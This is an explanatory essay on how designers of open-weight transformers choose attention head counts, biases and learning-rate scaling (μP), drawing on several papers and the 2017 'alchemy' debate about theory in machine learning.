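Recent open-weight models differ in their number of attention heads. The figures below for the 2026 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two models, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Width | Heads per layer | Width divided by heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 12,288 | 96 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |
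| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 128 | 56 |
| A.X K2 | 7,168 | 64 | 112 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and A.X K2 have the same width and 61 layers each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads and A.X K2 has 64. A.X K2's developers say they chose 64 to make the model more efficient to run, guided by experiments the Kimi team published in 2025. The last column no longer gives the head size for every model. Both DeepSeek models use heads of size 512, so the combined size of the heads in the larger model is about nine times its width.

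Some developers choose the number of heads to suit a particular chip. According to *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek matched the head count of its V3 model to the H800, an Nvidia chip, based on how fast the chip does arithmetic and moves data. The GLM-5 team thought this number was wrong for other hardware. They increased the head size from 192 to 256 and cut the number of heads by a third, which reduced the computation for each new token without changing the computation needed for training.

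Some researchers copy the number of heads from an earlier model. The models in *MS-GLA* (2026), which use a form of attention that needs less computation, have four heads because an earlier model of that type did. The earlier researchers had compared several head counts for speed and perplexity, so a copied number can be based on evidence even if nobody has repeated the comparison in the new model.

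### The cost of long texts

The most systematic attempt to calculate a good head count comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*. They call the custom of making the heads add up to the width arbitrary, and treat the number of heads as a free choice. The number of arithmetic operations needed to process one token is roughly

C = 2N + 4TLdn

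where N is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens in the text so far, L the number of layers, d the head size and n the number of heads. The first term is the same for any text, while the second grows with its length.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, 16 layers and 32 heads of size 64, the parameters account for 2.4 billion operations per token. Attention over earlier tokens adds about 1.1 billion after 8,000 tokens and 17 billion after 128,000. For long texts, using fewer heads and adding parameters elsewhere to make up for the lost quality can therefore take less computation.

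Chen and colleagues trained models with 21 head configurations at various sizes and fitted a scaling law to the loss for each configuration. They could then find the cheapest model that would reach a given loss, using a cost that combined memory and computation. The best number of heads varied with both the loss and the length of text:

| Target loss | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
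|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.6 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 2.4 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

For 128,000 tokens, they predicted that a model with 1.8 billion parameters and 8 heads would match the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's 32-head layout, while using about half the memory and 58 per cent less computation. When they trained both models, they did about equally well on common-sense questions.

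The bottom row is less informative, because 32 was the most heads they allowed. Their largest models were also far smaller than the DeepSeek models and A.X K2, and they kept the head size at 64 throughout. But the method can explain a head count in a way that copying can't. A model may have 8 heads rather than 32 partly because its designers expected users to submit long documents.

### Why many models have few biases

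Designers can also leave a type of parameter out completely. Each feed-forward layer in the original transformer computes

max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

A feed-forward layer with a width of 512 and 2,048 hidden units has about 2.1 million weights but only 2,560 biases in b₁ and b₂. Removing the biases saves almost no memory, so developers need another reason to leave them out.

In 2022, Google's developers left biases out of the weight layers and normalisation steps of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and reported that this made the training of large models more stable. They didn't explain why it had this effect. The practice was already spreading through shared code. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had left biases out of his feed-forward layers in 2020 because the code for Google's earlier T5 model did.

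Meta's Llama models also did without biases in their main layers, but Alibaba's Qwen team at first kept them for queries, keys and values, saying that they help a model handle texts longer than those it trained on. The key biases could have this effect because Qwen uses rotary encoding, without which they would have no effect at all. In 2025 the team removed these biases from Qwen3 and normalised the queries and keys instead, to keep training stable.

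OpenAI kept biases in the attention layers of its gpt-oss models and added another kind. Each head has a learned number b that enters the calculation of its attention shares:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i. If two tokens have scores of 0 and b is also 0, each token gets a third of the attention and the remaining third goes to no token. When no token is relevant, a head can therefore contribute very little.

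This version of b has a clearer justification than most. In the solvable model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, unfocused heads have to attend to irrelevant tokens, which adds noise, and fixing b at 0 reduces that noise. Models designed without such an option can still learn a substitute, as Llama-2-7B does with the massive activations that act as biases.

Biases can also affect the low-rank argument. If the head in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' two-token example had a query bias, the second token's query would no longer have to be 0, and the head could produce any pattern over the two tokens. With three tokens, some patterns would still be impossible.

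### A rule for the learning rate

Theorists have had more success with the hyperparameters that control training. The best-known result is the maximal update parametrisation (μP), a method for carrying a good learning rate over from a narrow network to a wide one. Critics of deep learning theory regard μP as the theory's main practical success.

As with lazy and rich training, the argument relies on random contributions mostly cancelling while the changes from training add up. If a hidden unit has n inputs of size about 1, random starting weights of size 1/√n give it a total of about 1. The Adam optimiser then moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is, which changes the total by about ηn. For one step to have the same effect at every width, η has to shrink as n grows:

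starting size of hidden weights ∝ 1/√width
learning rate for hidden weights (Adam) ∝ 1/width

If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. The output layer also needs smaller starting weights than usual to keep a wide network in the rich regime.

Under the usual parametrisation, the best learning rate shifts as a model gets wider, so engineers can't safely reuse a rate they found on a smaller model. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested a method that avoids this problem in work published in 2021. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It did better than the published model of that size, and the search used 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run.

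μP gives only the ratio between the learning rates at two widths, so engineers still have to find the learning rate at the first width by trial. μP also doesn't determine what width to use or how many attention heads to have.

μP changes how attention heads calculate their scores. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot product of a query and a key by √d, where d is the head size, because the dot product of two random lists of d numbers typically has a magnitude of about √d. μP divides by d instead. Yang and colleagues argued that training aligns queries with keys, so their dot product grows in proportion to d.

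### Infinitely many heads

A transformer can be made wider by enlarging its attention heads or adding more of them, and in theory the choice affects training. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) worked out how training behaves in each case in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*.

As the head size d goes to infinity, stable training with plain gradient descent requires dividing the attention scores by d, as in μP. But all the heads in a layer then learn the same pattern of attention, so the layer behaves as if it had only one head. In image models trained this way, the variation between heads shrank roughly as 1/d², while it didn't shrink in models that divided by √d.

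If the number of heads goes to infinity and the head size stays fixed, the heads remain different from one another. Each behaves like an independent draw from a distribution, and the network's output depends only on averages over that distribution. Early in training, the squared difference between a network with H heads and the infinite limit was roughly proportional to 1/H.

This is a reason to widen a transformer by adding heads instead of enlarging them, but it doesn't give a best number of heads, because more heads always bring the network closer to the limit and the theory ignores the compute they need. The theory also describes plain gradient descent exactly but Adam only roughly. When Bordelon and colleagues trained small language models with Adam, enlarging the heads helped much more when attention scores were divided by √d than when they were divided by d, so the scaling that gives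 a stable limit didn't work best at the sizes they tried.

### The alchemy dispute

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that so many design choices rest on trial and error. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, in a talk he wrote with Benjamin Recht for their acceptance of an award at the field's main conference. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real discoveries in metallurgy, glassmaking and medicine, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold.

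Rahimi worried that people were building systems for health care and public debate out of parts nobody understood, though he wasn't asking engineers to stop using methods that worked. He gave the example of an engineer whose training run failed because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers. He wanted more simple experiments and theorems to explain why the parts work, so that engineers could predict when they would fail.

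Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied within days that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before the theory that explains it, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because he believed researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade for lack of good theory, despite plenty of evidence that they worked.

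Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) could support either side of the argument over whether design choices need a theory. He tested several feed-forward layers in which one set of activations multiplies another, and found that some of them improved results. He offered no explanation, attributing their success to "divine benevolence". Many language models now use one of these variants. Waiting for a theory would have delayed a useful improvement, but without one, designers can't predict which other changes would make it stop working.

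Simon and colleagues also cite steam engines and aircraft, but to argue for more theory. Thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft. μP followed a similar order, appearing four years after the transformer and then reducing the compute needed to tune larger models.

Rahimi and Recht's complaint applies better to biases than to head counts, since developers have removed and restored biases for reasons they seldom explain in detail. For head counts, designers now have an option between copying and a full theory. They can use Chen and colleagues' method to work out how the best number of heads changes as texts get longer, although Chen and colleagues didn't derive their scaling laws from the equations of training.
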